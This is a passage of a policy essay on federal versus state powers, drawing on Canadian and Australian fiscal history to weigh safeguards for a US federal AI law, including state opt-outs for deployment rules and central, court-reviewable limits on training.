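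Requiring regional governments' consent may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Stegarescu found that centralization tends to increase where regional governments take part in central decisions, though this is only a correlation. A plausible reason is that regional leaders will give up some of their parliaments' power in return for money or a say in central decisions. Consent worked better in Canada because each province could refuse separately, and Quebec did. If a majority of provinces could have bound the rest, Quebec might have lost its income tax permanently.

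Guaranteed revenue protects a state's services more than its freedom to make its own choices. Since 2000 the Australian government has passed all the revenue from its goods and services tax to the states, which helps them pay for schools and hospitals. But a state can't raise the rate for its own residents if they want better schools. For AI safety rules, the main shortage is of people who can test a model, so a guaranteed grant for state inspectors would probably help more than a share of a tax.

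The most effective safeguard in these cases was the power to take back a function and the money for it. In 1965 Canada let provinces leave several joint programmes in exchange for room to raise their own taxes, and only Quebec accepted. A federal AI law could do the same for deployment rules. If Ohio wanted its own rules for hiring software, it could leave the federal scheme and receive the money Washington would have spent enforcing it there.

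That would not work for a limit on training, because a single state that left could host the training runs that the others had restricted. The safeguards for such a power have to apply at the centre. Congress could list the dangers that justify stopping a model and let developers and states challenge an order in court. The list should be more specific than the Radio Act's reference to the public interest, which let a commission created to prevent radio interference decide whether a doctor in Kansas could stay on the air.
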